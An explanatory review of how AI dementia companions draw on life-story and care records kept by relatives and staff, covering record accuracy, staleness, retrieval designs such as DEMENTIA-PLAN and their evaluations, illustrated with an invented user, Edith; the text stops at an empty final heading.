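# Grounding AI companions for people with dementia in records kept by relatives and care staff

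## What relatives and staff record, and how it reaches the companion

An AI companion is a program that holds conversations with a person, usually through a smart speaker, tablet or small robot, and often gives reminders. Some companions are for people with dementia, the progressive loss of memory and thinking caused by Alzheimer's disease and related conditions. The newer ones mostly produce their replies with a large language model, software that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a conversation plausibly. That text covers general subjects such as marriage and nursing, but not the life of the particular woman using the companion. If she asks which day her daughter is coming, the model can name a day even though it has no information about the visit.

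A user with memory loss may have no way of noticing when a companion invents something. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory assistant that records conversations and later answers questions about them, and its reasoning applies to companions too. The paper calls an invention about, say, what a relative said in the user's kitchen "not a degraded answer but a corrupted memory", because the user can check it only against their own recollection, which has failed. Anyone can, in principle, check a claim about the outside world against another source.

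Memory for recent events usually fails before memory for older ones, so a user may describe her first job in detail but not know whether she has had lunch. Ability also varies from day to day, and she may struggle on Wednesday with a question she answered easily on Monday. Jawaid and colleagues, writing about the milder impairment that sometimes precedes dementia, add that people lose recent conversational detail first but remain fairly able to act on a detail once somebody supplies it. If so, supplying the right detail can help a great deal, but supplying a wrong one does harm because the user acts on it.

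One remedy is to have relatives, friends or care staff (caregivers, for short) write down what they know about the user. These facts form a curated record, and each one is an entry. The companion's software gives the model some or all of the record before each reply.

### What goes into the record

Since before AI companions existed, families and care staff have done life-story work, which means collecting a person's biography and using it in their care. They often produce a Life Story Book. *Life Story Book to enhance communication in persons with dementia*, a review of earlier reviews, describes this as a personalised collection of life events and memories. A care worker who knows that a resident was a nurse can talk with her about nursing, and may understand why she wants to check on the other residents at night.

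It has never been very clear who is responsible for life-story work. Kindell, Burrow and colleagues (2014), in *Life story resources in dementia care*, compared eleven published guides and templates and could not tell whether the work was a formal task for staff or something informal for users and their families. One study in the systematic review *The use of life stories and its influence on persons with dementia* also reported complications over the division of labour and responsibility. The same uncertainty about who keeps the record up to date applies when a companion draws on it.

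*This is me* (2020), a leaflet from the British charity Alzheimer's Society, is a good example of a paper record. It has five pages of boxes to fill in, covering the name the user likes, the people who know them best, jobs, faith, favourite places, morning and evening routines, what upsets them and what calms them down. Users or the people supporting them can complete and update it at any time. Families may come to it late. Alzheimer's Society's *A valuable tool helping to personalise care for people with dementia* describes how Paula Thomas found the leaflet when her mother came to need carers, some time after being diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease.

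Sorting entries into four kinds helps a companion, because the kinds come from different people and go out of date at different speeds.

Life-story entries record where the user grew up, what work she did and what she is proud of. Relatives and old friends usually supply them. These entries hardly change because the events are over, though a relative may have got them wrong from the start. Entries about people give names, relationships and who is still alive. These also come mostly from the family, and they stay accurate for years until a death, a divorce or a new grandchild makes them out of date.

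Routine entries (mealtimes, walks, visiting days) go out of date fastest. In a care home, staff write them. *DEMENTIA-PLAN* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a dementia chatbot design tested on simulated patients, also separates staff's contributions from those of relatives. It takes the daily routine, which it describes as highly time-sensitive, from nurses' records, and life memories from interviews with family and friends.

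Care-plan entries cover medicines, allergies, diet and help with moving about. Nurses or other care staff usually write them, or a relative does if the user lives at home. An allergy may be lifelong while a dose may change within a week, and a mistake in either can injure someone. Life-story forms are a poor source for this information. The Alzheimer's Society leaflet, for example, is meant for use alongside care plans and carries the warning that it is "not a medical document". Its medication box covers how the user takes medicine, not which medicines they take.

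Three small lines on the leaflet's cover, "Date completed", "Completed by" and "With the help of", are important for a companion because they give the record's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and on what basis. But they apply to the leaflet as a whole, so if a daughter corrects one box two years later, a reader cannot tell which other boxes she reviewed. Software can attach provenance to every entry. Jawaid and colleagues do this by storing each remembered fact with the time, the speaker and a link to the words it came from.

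### An invented record: Edith

The following record and the people in it are invented. Edith, the user, is 84 and has a daughter, Ruth, and a son, Mark.

| | Entry | Kind | Provenance | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Her husband Alan died in 2019 | People | Written by Ruth | |
| E2 | Ruth visits on Tuesdays | Routine | Written a year ago | The day has since changed to Thursday |
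| E3 | Lunch is at 12:00 | Routine | Written by staff | |
| E4 | She is allergic to penicillin | Care plan | Written by a nurse | |
| E5 | She nursed in Leeds | Life story | Written by Mark | Edith says it was Bradford |

### From the form to the reply

*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole path from caregivers' records to conversation in Speaking Memories, a system in which a robot talks with people with dementia about their own photographs. Before a session, caregivers use a web portal called MemoryLane to upload photographs and stories and answer a survey. The survey follows a clinical checklist, the 6Ms: what matters, meaningful activities, mealtimes, medications and treatments, mobility, and making personal care comfortable.

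*From Checking to Sensemaking* (2025) presents a design for a reminder system that starts with an interview or questionnaire about routines, relationships and critical tasks. Caregivers then enter reminders one at a time, each with a type, a text and a priority. *Using Life Story Techniques with Diverse Communities* (Wilk, Cordell and colleagues, 2021) reports on LifeBio Memory, which automatically turns spoken life-story interviews into text. The collection method probably affects which errors end up in the record, since people skip boxes on forms and speech recognition gets surnames wrong.

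The software then stores the entries, most simply as text under headings or in a database with a field for each fact. A more elaborate option is a knowledge graph, which represents people, events and activities as nodes and joins them with labelled links. Song and colleagues use two graphs. In the memory graph, links marked "experienced" connect people to the events of their lives. In the routine graph, links labelled for taking part or supervising connect people to activities such as meals and therapy sessions, and each activity has a time and a place. In Edith's graph, a link marked "daughter" would lead from Edith to Ruth and another link from Ruth to her visits, so a question about "my daughter" could reach E2 even though E2 does not contain the word "daughter". Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) note in *HaluMem*, a test of memory software for chatbots, that graphs take more resources to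 build and maintain than plain text, and that an update that reaches one node but misses another introduces new errors.

When the user speaks, the software selects information for the prompt, the input the model receives before it produces a reply. The model stores no information about Edith's life between replies, so the software has to do this every time. In Speaking Memories, the prompt for each turn contains the user's profile from the portal, the photograph under discussion, the user's latest words, up to three camera stills of the user's face, advice on conducting this sort of conversation, and some of the exchange so far. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the reply and the robot speaks it.

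Suppose Edith asks on a Tuesday morning whether Ruth is coming. Every step works as designed: the software puts E2 and today's date into the prompt, and the model answers yes, because Ruth comes on Tuesdays. Edith then waits for her by the window.

### All of the record, or a few entries

Zhao and colleagues put the stored profile into the prompt at every turn. Song and colleagues instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches the store for text relevant to the user's words and gives the model only what it finds. Their software identifies the people, places, things and events in an utterance, checks what the user should be doing at that hour, and fetches the best-matching nodes from each graph. If those look inadequate, it searches again with more keywords, and if that fails too, it asks the user to say more.

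There is evidence that a model can answer less accurately when it is sent everything than when it is sent selected passages. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized model 500 questions, each about a long chat history. The model answered 22.2% correctly with the history itself in the prompt and 78.0% with ten passages from a good search. But these histories were far longer than a completed life-story leaflet, which probably comes to a couple of thousand words. The researchers capped each history at 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, and dropped the oldest part of any that ran over, so some of the answers may have been missing from the prompt.

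*ContextFact* (2026) reports a related comparison that used an answer key to select the relevant sessions. On questions about time, or questions that drew on several parts of the conversation, those sessions alone gave better results than the full conversation. Irrelevant text therefore seems to make the results worse, although a search in real use would have to find the relevant sessions without an answer key.

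For a record the size of Edith's, sending everything looks like the better choice. Even fifty entries take up little room, and sending them all avoids a search that might miss the penicillin entry. Retrieval becomes worth its complications when the store also holds years of nursing notes or transcripts of past conversations. A companion can also do both. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease that manages calendars and to-do lists, and that loads the user's medications and allergies with every request.

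### Facts that no caregiver wrote

Many companions build a second store of information from their conversations with the user. An industry source in WTOP's *AI Care Companions for Seniors* says that the devices "learn" from the user's interactions and responses. In practice, software extracts apparent facts about the user from the conversation, often with the help of another language model, and saves them.

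Current memory systems record facts from conversations rather badly. Chen and colleagues tested several commercial and research systems on long invented conversations for which they knew the correct facts. For every system whose stored facts they could inspect, accuracy was below 62%. The systems were worse at updating facts, and most missed more than half of the changes they should have made. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her old dislike of them, but the system stores that she dislikes parrots.

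Software also infers things about people without enough evidence. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages in total, and separated what each person had stated (the profile) from how the person thinks, feels and decides (the persona). The systems it tested recovered a good part of each persona but also added traits that the conversations didn't support. None of this work concerned people with dementia, for whom the method has a further weakness because it relies on the user's own statements. If Edith says one evening that Alan is late home from work, a program that collects facts from conversation could well store that Alan is alive and employed.

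A caregiver's entry can also be wrong, but someone can call Ruth, who wrote it, and ask. Facts the software infers can also be traced to their source, but only if the designers keep the evidence. Jawaid and colleagues store the speaker's exact words beside the software's summary for this purpose. If a companion stores both kinds of fact together without marking which is which, no one can tell which ones a caregiver wrote and can be asked about.

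### When the entry is right and the reply is wrong

The search is the first step at which a correct entry can be lost on its way to the companion. Jawaid and colleagues list questions that defeat each common search method. A search for matching words finds the name of a medicine but fails if the user asks about her "tablets" and the record has "medicine". A search for similar meaning handles that but does poorly on rare proper names, which make up much of a record about someone's family. Both methods fail on "What did she say yesterday?", which has almost no subject matter to match. The quality of the search software also makes a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one meaning-based search with a stronger one and changed nothing else, accuracy on the same 500 questions rose from 63.2% to 78.0%.

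The entry may also reach the prompt and have no effect on the reply. *ContextFact* treats this as a source of error separate from storage and search, and better search cannot fix it. It probably explains part of the poor result with whole chat histories in the prompt, since the answer must often have been in the text.

Perhaps the most common worry with a companion is the opposite, that the model uses the entry but adds to it. E5 gives only a city and an occupation. A warm, chatty reply about Edith's nursing days needs more detail, and the model can invent a hospital, a ward and a strict matron. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists missing details, such as the time or place of an event, as one cause, because the software fills the gaps with assumptions. To prevent this, REMORA allows the model to answer only from the records that the search returned and requires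 it to show which ones it used. If those records don't suffice, the model must say that the memory is not available. The rule still relies on the model's own judgement of whether the records suffice, as its designers acknowledge. It also suits factual questions better than reminiscence, where replies that never go beyond the record would be dull.

Two experiments suggest that personal facts in a prompt also affect answers that don't need them. Behnam and colleagues gave models the same earlier messages under two labels. The models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the label was "memories" than when it was "earlier messages", even where nothing from the past was needed. A companion that did this might bring up Alan's death while Edith was chatting about the weather. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models got some general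 knowledge questions wrong when given a user's history, but right without it. They used fairly small models and the histories were old chats, so it is uncertain how far this applies to a short list of family facts.

### When the record itself is wrong

E2, "Ruth visits on Tuesdays", is a stale entry, meaning that it was true when somebody wrote it but no longer is. The wording doesn't show this. The date of writing might help if the software keeps it and passes it on, but an equally old entry could still be true. The survey of agent errors describes a common design in which agents treat their stored memory as accurate without checking it.

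E5 has produced a record conflict, which is any case in which the user says something that contradicts an entry. Edith may be right here, because she was there, memory for early working life often lasts, and Mark may have the story second-hand. If she said instead that Alan was coming home for tea, that would conflict with E1, and the record would be right. The text of the entries does not show whether to trust the user or the record.

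An editing error happens when a person or program adds, changes or deletes an entry wrongly, or when the wrong person makes the edit. Song and colleagues describe graphs that update continuously from interactions with the user. A design like that might delete E4 after Edith had insisted a few times that she is not allergic to anything. Yadav and colleagues prevent this for allergies and medications, which neither the user nor the assistant can change in conversation, but they let both edit the calendar and to-do list. Yadav and colleagues also log every change the assistant makes. Without a log of this kind, a caregiver looking at Edith's four remaining entries could not tell that there had been a fifth.

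## How accurate and current life-story and care records are

An entry can be wrong before any software handles it. A relative may never have known the fact. If Mark was born after Edith left nursing, he can only repeat what he heard at home. A relative may also remember a different version from the user's, as with Leeds and Bradford, or the fact may have changed since somebody wrote it down, as with Ruth's visiting day. Each error needs its own check. An old colleague could supply what Mark never knew, and an employment record could settle whether Leeds or Bradford is right, but only someone who reviews the record regularly will notice that Ruth now visits on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

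Evaluations of life-story work have mostly examined whether it made people feel better or changed how staff saw them, so their findings on accuracy are largely incidental.

### Who writes life stories, and who goes back to them

The most detailed account of everyday practice is *Improving care for people with dementia* (Gridley, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a feasibility study that Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded. In early 2014 the team sent a questionnaire to 567 services in England, including care homes, memory clinics and hospital wards, and analysed the answers of the 189 that were doing life-story work. The team also surveyed relatives through a carers' network, and 39 of those who replied had looked after someone who had a life-story record.

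Nearly all the services (95%) said that the person with dementia took part, and just as many said that relatives did. Of the 39 relatives, 34 had worked on the life story themselves, but only 24 said that the person with dementia had, and nine had done it alone. The two groups were describing different life stories. But many of the people answering for care homes were managers, who may have given the answer that good practice called for, as Gridley and colleagues suspected with another of their questions. Only a quarter of the services trained relatives before they started.

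The University of York's summary of the project distinguishes life stories that people with dementia make themselves, out of pride in the life they have led, from those that services make, often with a staff member or relative working through a template. A focus-group member with dementia described the services' version as a way for others to get to know people like them "when we couldn't properly represent ourselves". The record an AI companion uses has the same purpose, and the person it describes may have had just as little part in writing it.

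The Alzheimer's Society leaflet *This is me* is a template of this sort. Johnston and Narayanasamy (2016), in *Exploring psychosocial interventions for people with dementia that enhance personhood*, group personal profile documents with life-story work and reminiscence. They reviewed 36 articles and reports for ways these activities support a person's identity and leave something behind for others. They did not grade the quality of the studies or set out to learn whether profiles are accurate.

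Gridley and colleagues describe what happened to completed templates on three hospital wards where staff gave relatives a form to fill in. One ward kept the handwritten booklets in the main office. On another, staff made electronic books, put life-story information on bedroom walls and used it to calm patients. The third kept any returned forms with the care records.

Only 28% of services said that they added both newly discovered facts about the past and recent events to life stories. Among the 39 relatives, 14 said that nobody had added to the life story after it was made, while ten said that someone added recent events as they happened. Sixteen of the life stories contained nothing about the person's present life. A lack of updates matters little for life-story entries, but entries about people and routines will go out of date if services treat them the same way. The survey is now twelve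 years old, and homes that have moved to electronic records since then may do better.

Errors also last longer when few people read the record. Only 24% of the services said that all staff could look at the life story, and none of the general care homes did. A night care assistant who knows that Edith now takes her tea without milk can't correct the record if she has never seen it. Relatives most often chose helping care workers to provide better care as the most important use of a life story, but they reported that care staff used it rather little, and a good number didn't know whether staff used it at all. Twelve of the relatives said that copies were kept in more than one place, usually one with them and another at the care home, so a correction to one copy could easily miss the other.

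Families also leave things out on purpose. Sixty-one percent of the services said this sometimes happened, and 84% of those said some things were too upsetting to include. Relatives had a say in these decisions at 90% of the services that reported them. The person with dementia had a say at 68%, and at only 55% of the homes that specialised in dementia. For a companion, such an omission could be worse than a mistake. If Ruth had found her father's death too painful to write down, Edith's record would include her husband, Alan, but not his death.

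Some residents never get a record. Gridley and colleagues introduced life-story work in six care homes, but staff did it with only 23 of the 39 residents who had joined the study. Two homes gave an activities co-ordinator protected time and did the work with all 13 of their participating residents. Two others each changed managers twice and did it with three of 12. Making and using a life story cost an average of £37.42 per resident over 16 weeks, so money is probably less of an obstacle than not having anyone whose job it is. A companion's record will presumably also depend on someone having the job of making it.

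### What the evaluations measured

In the six homes, the team measured residents' quality of life, their relationships with relatives, staff attitudes and burnout, and costs. Twelve of the 39 residents could complete one of the quality-of-life questionnaires, and their scores had improved six months later. Staff attitudes to dementia also improved, but only 18 of 50 staff filled in one of the attitude questionnaires at both the start and the end, and the training alone might explain the change. Relatives' ratings of their own experience got worse in the care homes and better on the hospital wards, and Gridley and colleagues were not sure that life-story work had caused either change.

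A larger programme in Ohio had a similar result. Rose, Ejaz and Polk (2020), in *Developing Life Stories for Nursing Home Residents*, interviewed 238 residents of 16 nursing homes before they told their life stories, straight afterwards, and about a month after most of the finished books had arrived. Symptoms of depression improved significantly, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the life stories caused this. The residents' cognitive scores fell over the same period, so the people best placed to spot a mistake in the book were, on average, less able to do so by the time they had it.

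None of these outcomes depends on the life story being accurate. Edith could happily talk about nursing for half an hour with a care assistant who has the wrong city in mind, and the assistant might still respect her more afterwards. Gridley and colleagues also could not tell whether the benefits came from the finished product or from the time somebody spent with the person while making it. An AI companion receives only the finished text, so even a clear benefit from life-story work might not carry over to the companion.

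### What relatives never knew

The website Living Memory Home for Dementia Care Pairs helps relatives collect a life story directly from the person with dementia. Its writing prompts go through the stages of life from early childhood, and users can add photographs with captions. *Digital Reminiscence for Predeath Grief Among Family Caregivers of Patients With Dementia* (Falzarano, Greenfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial with 68 pairs in the United States, each a caregiver and a person with mild to moderate dementia living in the community. For two weeks, 34 pairs had the full site and 34 had a version with neutral journal prompts about the present. Fifty-four pairs completed the trial.

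The main results concern caregivers' grief at losing someone who is still alive, scored from 12 to 60. Grief fell by about 3.3 points in the reminiscence group and rose by about half a point in the other. That difference was significant (P = .03) on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement; the usual two-sided test would give roughly .06. The two groups' final grief scores did not differ significantly, and neither did the changes in relationship quality, although a HealthDay news story (2026) reported that relationships had improved. Nobody checked whether the memories the pairs wrote down were accurate.

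The caregivers' comments are more useful here than the scores. One told the researchers that talking with their father had taught them "things I had not known before", and another said their mother spoke of things "she has never told me". Two remarks in a news story cannot show how common such gaps in relatives' knowledge are, but the ages of the people involved help explain them. More than half of the caregivers were adult children. The caregivers were 49 on average and the people they looked after were 75, so a typical son or daughter was born after the parent's childhood and schooling, and probably after their first job.

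Care homes may have even less information to work from. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* compares quality-of-life ratings by 63 residents of ten homes with ratings by one relative of each. Of these relatives, 46% were sons or daughters and only 16% were spouses or partners. Another 22% were sons- or daughters-in-law, who would normally have been adults when they met the resident. If the same relatives filled in a life-story form, many would be recording events they had only heard about.

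The obvious remedy is to ask the person while they can still answer. Falzarano and colleagues excluded people with advanced dementia because they might not have been able to use the site. But in the English survey, 26 of the 39 life stories were made at least a year after the memory problems began, and eight of those more than five years after.

Care staff also have gaps in what they know. In *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care*, Nyamathi, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) wrote nine personas (profiles of fictional people with dementia), each with a map of the person's typical day, to inform the design of a conversational robot. Fifteen people rated the personas and maps, mostly nurses and care workers, along with two relatives, two doctors and two robot designers.

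Completeness got the lowest marks, with a median of 4.50 out of 5 for the personas and 4.38 for the daily maps. The raters wanted to know what upsets Denise, how advanced Ralph's heart failure is, whether another resident can walk without a wheelchair, and what jobs and hobbies people had before dementia. These questions cover life-story, routine and care-plan entries, and no single caregiver could answer them all. A daughter may know about the hobbies, a night nurse about trips to the toilet, and a doctor about the heart failure.

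The profiles' median credibility score was 5, but this shows only that they seemed believable, and a wrong entry about a real user can seem just as believable. The raters came from the research team's professional network and chose the profiles that felt familiar to them. Each profile also combined several people, so nobody could point out a false detail.

### When relatives and the person give different answers

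A more direct check is to put the same questions to the person and to a proxy, someone who answers or decides on the person's behalf. Neller, Towsley and Wong (2020), in *Me & My Wishes Videos*, used recordings of care-home residents with dementia talking about the care they wanted, including treatment near the end of life. They compared what the residents said about six treatments with their medical records and with the answers of 49 relatives and 37 staff. Mismatches between the records and the videos were most common for intravenous fluids (57.1%). For relatives and staff, mismatches were most common for life support (69.4% and 82.2%).

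These are the highest figures out of six treatments, and they concern medical decisions. They are relevant to care-plan entries but don't show how well Ruth knows what her mother likes for breakfast. The likely explanation, that residents had attached conditions to their answers, does apply more widely. They would accept a treatment if it was temporary, relieved suffering or could return them to their usual health. A form with a yes-or-no box loses the condition, and so does a relative who remembers only the "no". "Edith doesn't like company at lunch" could leave out a condition in the same way if she said she doesn't like it when the dining room is noisy. Storing her own words beside the entry would help.

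Comparisons like this need a person who can still give a considered answer. Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016), in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, interviewed 60 pairs in which the person had early dementia and still had decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice. Both members of each pair answered a questionnaire about treatment in the person's present health, after a severe stroke with coma, and with terminal cancer. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, 41 of the 63 residents had mild to moderate impairment, but three others who were willing to take part fell below the cognitive threshold. Agreement figures from such studies therefore describe people who could still correct a record themselves. Once a companion has to rely entirely on relatives, nobody can check the relatives'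 answers against the person's own.

A person and their proxy can also agree about visits or biography and both be wrong. Edith and Ruth's brother, for example, may both say that Ruth comes on Tuesdays because both remember the old arrangement. With a preference, what the person says comes close to being the fact, and a relative who says otherwise is mistaken, at least for that day. A third of the relatives in the quality-of-life comparison answered on a different day from the resident, so the two could disagree without either being wrong.

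They can also disagree with no way of telling who is right. Nyamathi and colleagues warn that people with dementia may confabulate (fill gaps in memory with false details without realising it). For moderate to severe dementia, they recommend relatives, friends and caregivers as the most reliable source. That is sensible, but the most reliable person available may still misremember the city. An old payslip would be better evidence than either Mark's or Edith's memory. Neither Gridley and colleagues nor Falzarano and colleagues compared life stories with documents, so their work doesn't show how often relatives remember a different version or how often that version is correct.

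### How long preferences and routines stay true

Researchers in the United States developed the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory, a questionnaire about everyday preferences, for nursing homes. In *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany*, Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues (2021) used a German translation with 48 older people who lived in nursing homes, had care at home or attended day care. They repeated it with 41 of the participants two weeks later. Preferences about body care and professional care were important in nursing homes. In home care, social contact and eating and drinking were also important.

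A move into a care home may therefore change what matters to someone, so a record that a daughter wrote while her mother lived at home is probably worth reviewing after the move. This evidence is weak, because the people in each setting were different. Two weeks is also too short to show whether preferences last for months, and an answer that changes within a fortnight may reflect a bad day or an ambiguous question. The inventory also measures how important things are, so Edith might keep rating her meals as very important while the food she enjoys changes completely. Neither this study nor the comparisons with proxies followed everyday preferences for months, so they offer no basis for a rule such as "review likes and dislikes every quarter".

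Facts about staff and services can change faster than that. When Gridley and colleagues e-mailed their survey in February 2014, some of the contact details that care organisations had supplied in December were already wrong. Organisations had closed or changed e-mail provider, and some of the staff due to answer had left. An entry such as "Joan helps her wash in the mornings" could go out of date just as quickly, and a relative who visits once a week might not hear that Joan has left.

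### Care plans

Research on life stories barely covers care-plan entries. The English services seldom put medical or care needs into a life story, although homes that specialised in dementia were the most likely to say that they always did. A home that does this records Edith's diet or medicines in two places, and when they change, staff will probably update the care plan and forget the life story. A companion that draws on the life story would then have outdated information.

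Getting information out of care records can also be hard. Gridley and colleagues tried to collect data on medicines, incidents and the use of health services, much of it from residents' records. This was slow and complicated in every setting, though it went better when a researcher was there to help. Only two homes supplied figures on antipsychotic prescribing for the whole home. A care plan copied straight into a companion will probably have gaps, although these difficulties don't show that the records were wrong.

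An audit checks a sample of care plans for missing sections and overdue reviews, so it would find an empty allergy box but not a plan that a nurse signs every month without rereading. To find that, someone has to compare the plan with another source, such as the current prescription, a morning spent watching how the resident gets dressed, or the resident's own words. Neller and colleagues compared medical records with the videos in this way, but only for treatment near the end of life. None of these studies gives an error rate for medicines, allergies, diet or mobility.

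## Retrieval designs and their tests on simulated patients

Even if Edith's relatives and nurses have recorded everything correctly, the companion still has to find the entry that answers her question and reply sensibly. Designers were working on this problem before large language models, and their systems handled personal facts in very different ways.

### Before large language models

MARIO, a robot that a European project tried out in three countries, relied heavily on facts from caregivers. Asprino, Gangemi and colleagues describe its reminiscence software in *Knowledge-driven Support for Reminiscence on Companion Robots* (2017). Relatives and care staff could enter the person's biography, family relationships and life events, and label photographs, on a web page. Each kind of event had fixed fields, such as two partners, a place and a date for a marriage. The software filled in question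 templates with these details, for example naming the relative in a photograph and asking where it was taken. It asked only questions with a known answer, compared the user's reply with that answer, and then gave a hint, supplied the answer or moved on.

Software that only fills in templates can't invent details such as a hospital or a strict matron, but it checks the person's answers against the record. If it asked Edith where she had worked as a nurse, she would say Bradford, and it would correct her to Leeds, the city in her record.

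*The Perceptions of People with Dementia and Key Stakeholders Regarding the Use* (Casey, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the project tried MARIO, researchers collected and uploaded the photographs, often with help from family, carers and friends in collecting them. MARIO also had a calendar that reminded people of birthdays and visits. The calendar would go out of date much sooner than the photographs.

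*Automatic Reminiscence Therapy for Dementia* (Carós, Garolera and colleagues, 2020) describes Elisabot, a chatbot that had no stored facts about the user. One neural network produced questions from the user's photographs and another commented on the answers. Elisabot could not tell whether an answer was right, and its comments sometimes contradicted what the user had said. For example, when a patient said a picture was from last year, Elisabot replied that it was a long time ago. Two people with mild cognitive impairment and two healthy adults tried the chatbot. The two with impairment found it engaging but difficult, because they had to work to remember the answers. Carós and colleagues concluded that somebody needs to be there to help.

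A chatbot could also build the record from the user's own answers, as Nikitina, Callaioli and Baez (2018) proposed in *Smart Conversational Agents for Reminiscence*. In their example, the user says that a photograph shows Chicago. The software already has a note that the user was born in Trento, so a rule prompts it to ask whether this was a visit. The user replies that they lived in Chicago in the 1980s, and the software stores that as a new fact. The paper presents this as an untested concept for older people in general. If the user had dementia, the software would store mistaken answers as facts too.

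Some designs with large language models still use an answer key. *A Goal-Oriented Chatbot for Engaging the Elderly Through Family Photo Conversations* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to ask older people about family photographs, check their answers and gently correct them. It relies on face recognition for the answer to "who is in the photo?", so if two sisters are confused, the chatbot will correct a user who has named the right one.

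### How DEMENTIA-PLAN searches two graphs

DEMENTIA-PLAN, the design by Song and colleagues, searches its routine graph and its memory graph separately. Suppose Edith asks on a Tuesday morning, "Is Ruth coming today?" A language model picks out the person, Ruth, and the event, a visit, to use as search keywords. The software also looks up Edith's activity for that hour in the routine graph.

It then gives each node in the two graphs a score:

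score = relevance to the keywords × weight of the graph

Both graphs start with a weight of 0.5. The software takes the highest-scoring nodes from each graph, adds the current activity, and passes everything to the language model. The model rates how well this material deals with what the user said. If the rating reaches a threshold, the model writes the reply. Otherwise, the model adjusts the weights and suggests related keywords, and the software searches again. After a set number of failed attempts, the companion asks the user for more specific information.

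The figures below are invented. They compare E2 with an entry about Ruth's wedding in the memory graph.

| Entry | Graph | Relevance | Score with both weights at 0.5 | Score with routine at 0.3 and memory at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2, Ruth visits on Tuesdays | Routine | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Ruth's wedding | Memory | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

With equal weights, E2 scores higher. If the model inferred that Edith wanted to reminisce and moved the weight to the memory graph, the wedding entry would score higher than E2, even though neither entry's relevance had changed.

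It is unclear how much the weights affect the results in practice. Song and colleagues write that the software selects the best nodes from each graph separately. Multiplying every node's score in a graph by the same number can't change the nodes' order within that graph, so the software would select the same nodes whatever the weights were. The weights would matter if the software later merged the two lists or took more nodes from the graph with the larger weight, but the paper doesn't describe either step. Without either step, any improvement on a second search would have to come from the extra keywords.

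E2 is stale, but it still has a relevance of 0.9 and a score of 0.45 because the formula has no term for an entry's age. Looking up the current activity doesn't help, since the lookup uses the same routine graph, which would show on Tuesday at two o'clock that Ruth is visiting.

The model's rating probably wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Song and colleagues intend it to cover factual accuracy, but it is based only on Edith's question and the retrieved nodes, and E2 fully answers the question. A stale entry can do more harm than a missing one in this design, because if the routine graph had no entry about Ruth's visits, the rating would probably be low and the companion might ask Edith what she meant.

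The formula has no term for an entry's author either. If Mark told the interviewer that Edith nursed in Leeds and an old colleague said Bradford, the two entries could have the same score, and nothing would show that the colleague had worked with her.

Asking the user for more information can also fail. It works if Edith's question was vague, but she may have asked about Ruth because she can't remember the arrangement. In that case, another question won't help her and may upset her.

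### One hundred invented patients

To test the design, Song and colleagues used a language model to create DementiaGraph, a set of 100 fictional patients. Each has a profile, a log of daily activities and summaries of interviews about family and friends. Of the patients' questions, 80% were clear and 20% contained some confusion. The nine kinds of confusion came from clinical research and included mixing up past and present, repeating a question, and thinking Christmas is coming.

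One kind of confusion in the dataset is very close to Edith's situation. A patient asks whether Sarah will visit this afternoon, since she usually comes around this time, and this counts as a reference to an appointment that doesn't exist. With a real user, Sarah might have changed her visiting day and told her mother on the phone but not the staff. DementiaGraph doesn't seem to contain such cases, because in its list of confusions any mismatch with the record is the patient's mistake. A companion that always treated the record as correct could therefore do well on it.

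The experiments also covered only single exchanges, so the companion never had to answer the same question repeatedly or respond to someone who rejected its answer. For future work, Song and colleagues list longer conversations and updating the graphs from patients' feedback.

Song and colleagues used two automatic measures to compare the companion's replies with reference replies. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, and a score of 1 means that they contain the same words. The companion scored 0.48 on clear questions and 0.42 on confused ones. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, it scored 0.91 and 0.88. Song and colleagues attribute the lower scores on confused questions to the many ways of comforting somebody. They may be right, but the scores would also fall if the companion made more mistakes on those questions.

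Word overlap is a poor way to find factual errors. If the reference reply is "Ruth is coming to see you on Thursday" and the companion's reply is "Ruth is coming to see you on Tuesday", the day is wrong, but seven of the eight words match, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.88. The reply "Your daughter visits this Thursday" is correct but shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 0.15.

In the other part of the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated replies from three versions of the system and from human caregivers on five qualities, using a scale from 0 to 10.

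| Version | Coherence | Empathy | Memory support | Emotional safety | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine graph only | 8.12 | 7.56 | 6.03 | 8.71 | 7.95 |
| Both graphs | 8.76 | 8.40 | 7.12 | 9.22 | 8.01 |
| Both graphs, with repeated searching | 8.95 | 8.48 | 7.88 | 9.44 | 8.60 |
| Human caregivers | 9.46 | 8.48 | 8.06 | 9.49 | 9.32 |

Adding the memory graph raised ratings for memory support the most, by 1.09 points, and hardly changed those for problem solving. This is unsurprising, since a companion that knows only the day's timetable can say little to someone who asks about her sister. The repeated searching added 0.76 points for memory support, 0.59 for problem solving and 0.08 for empathy. Song and colleagues don't report how much the ratings varied between replies, so it is hard to interpret a difference as small as the one for empathy.

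The comparison leaves out two simpler systems. One is a language model with no record, which would show how much the routine graph contributes. The other is a model that receives the whole record every time, as the robot in the Speaking Memories system does with its user profile, according to Zhao and colleagues. For a user with fifty entries, supplying the whole record might work as well as two graphs and a repeated search, and it would be much easier to maintain.

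### Whether the past is a safe subject

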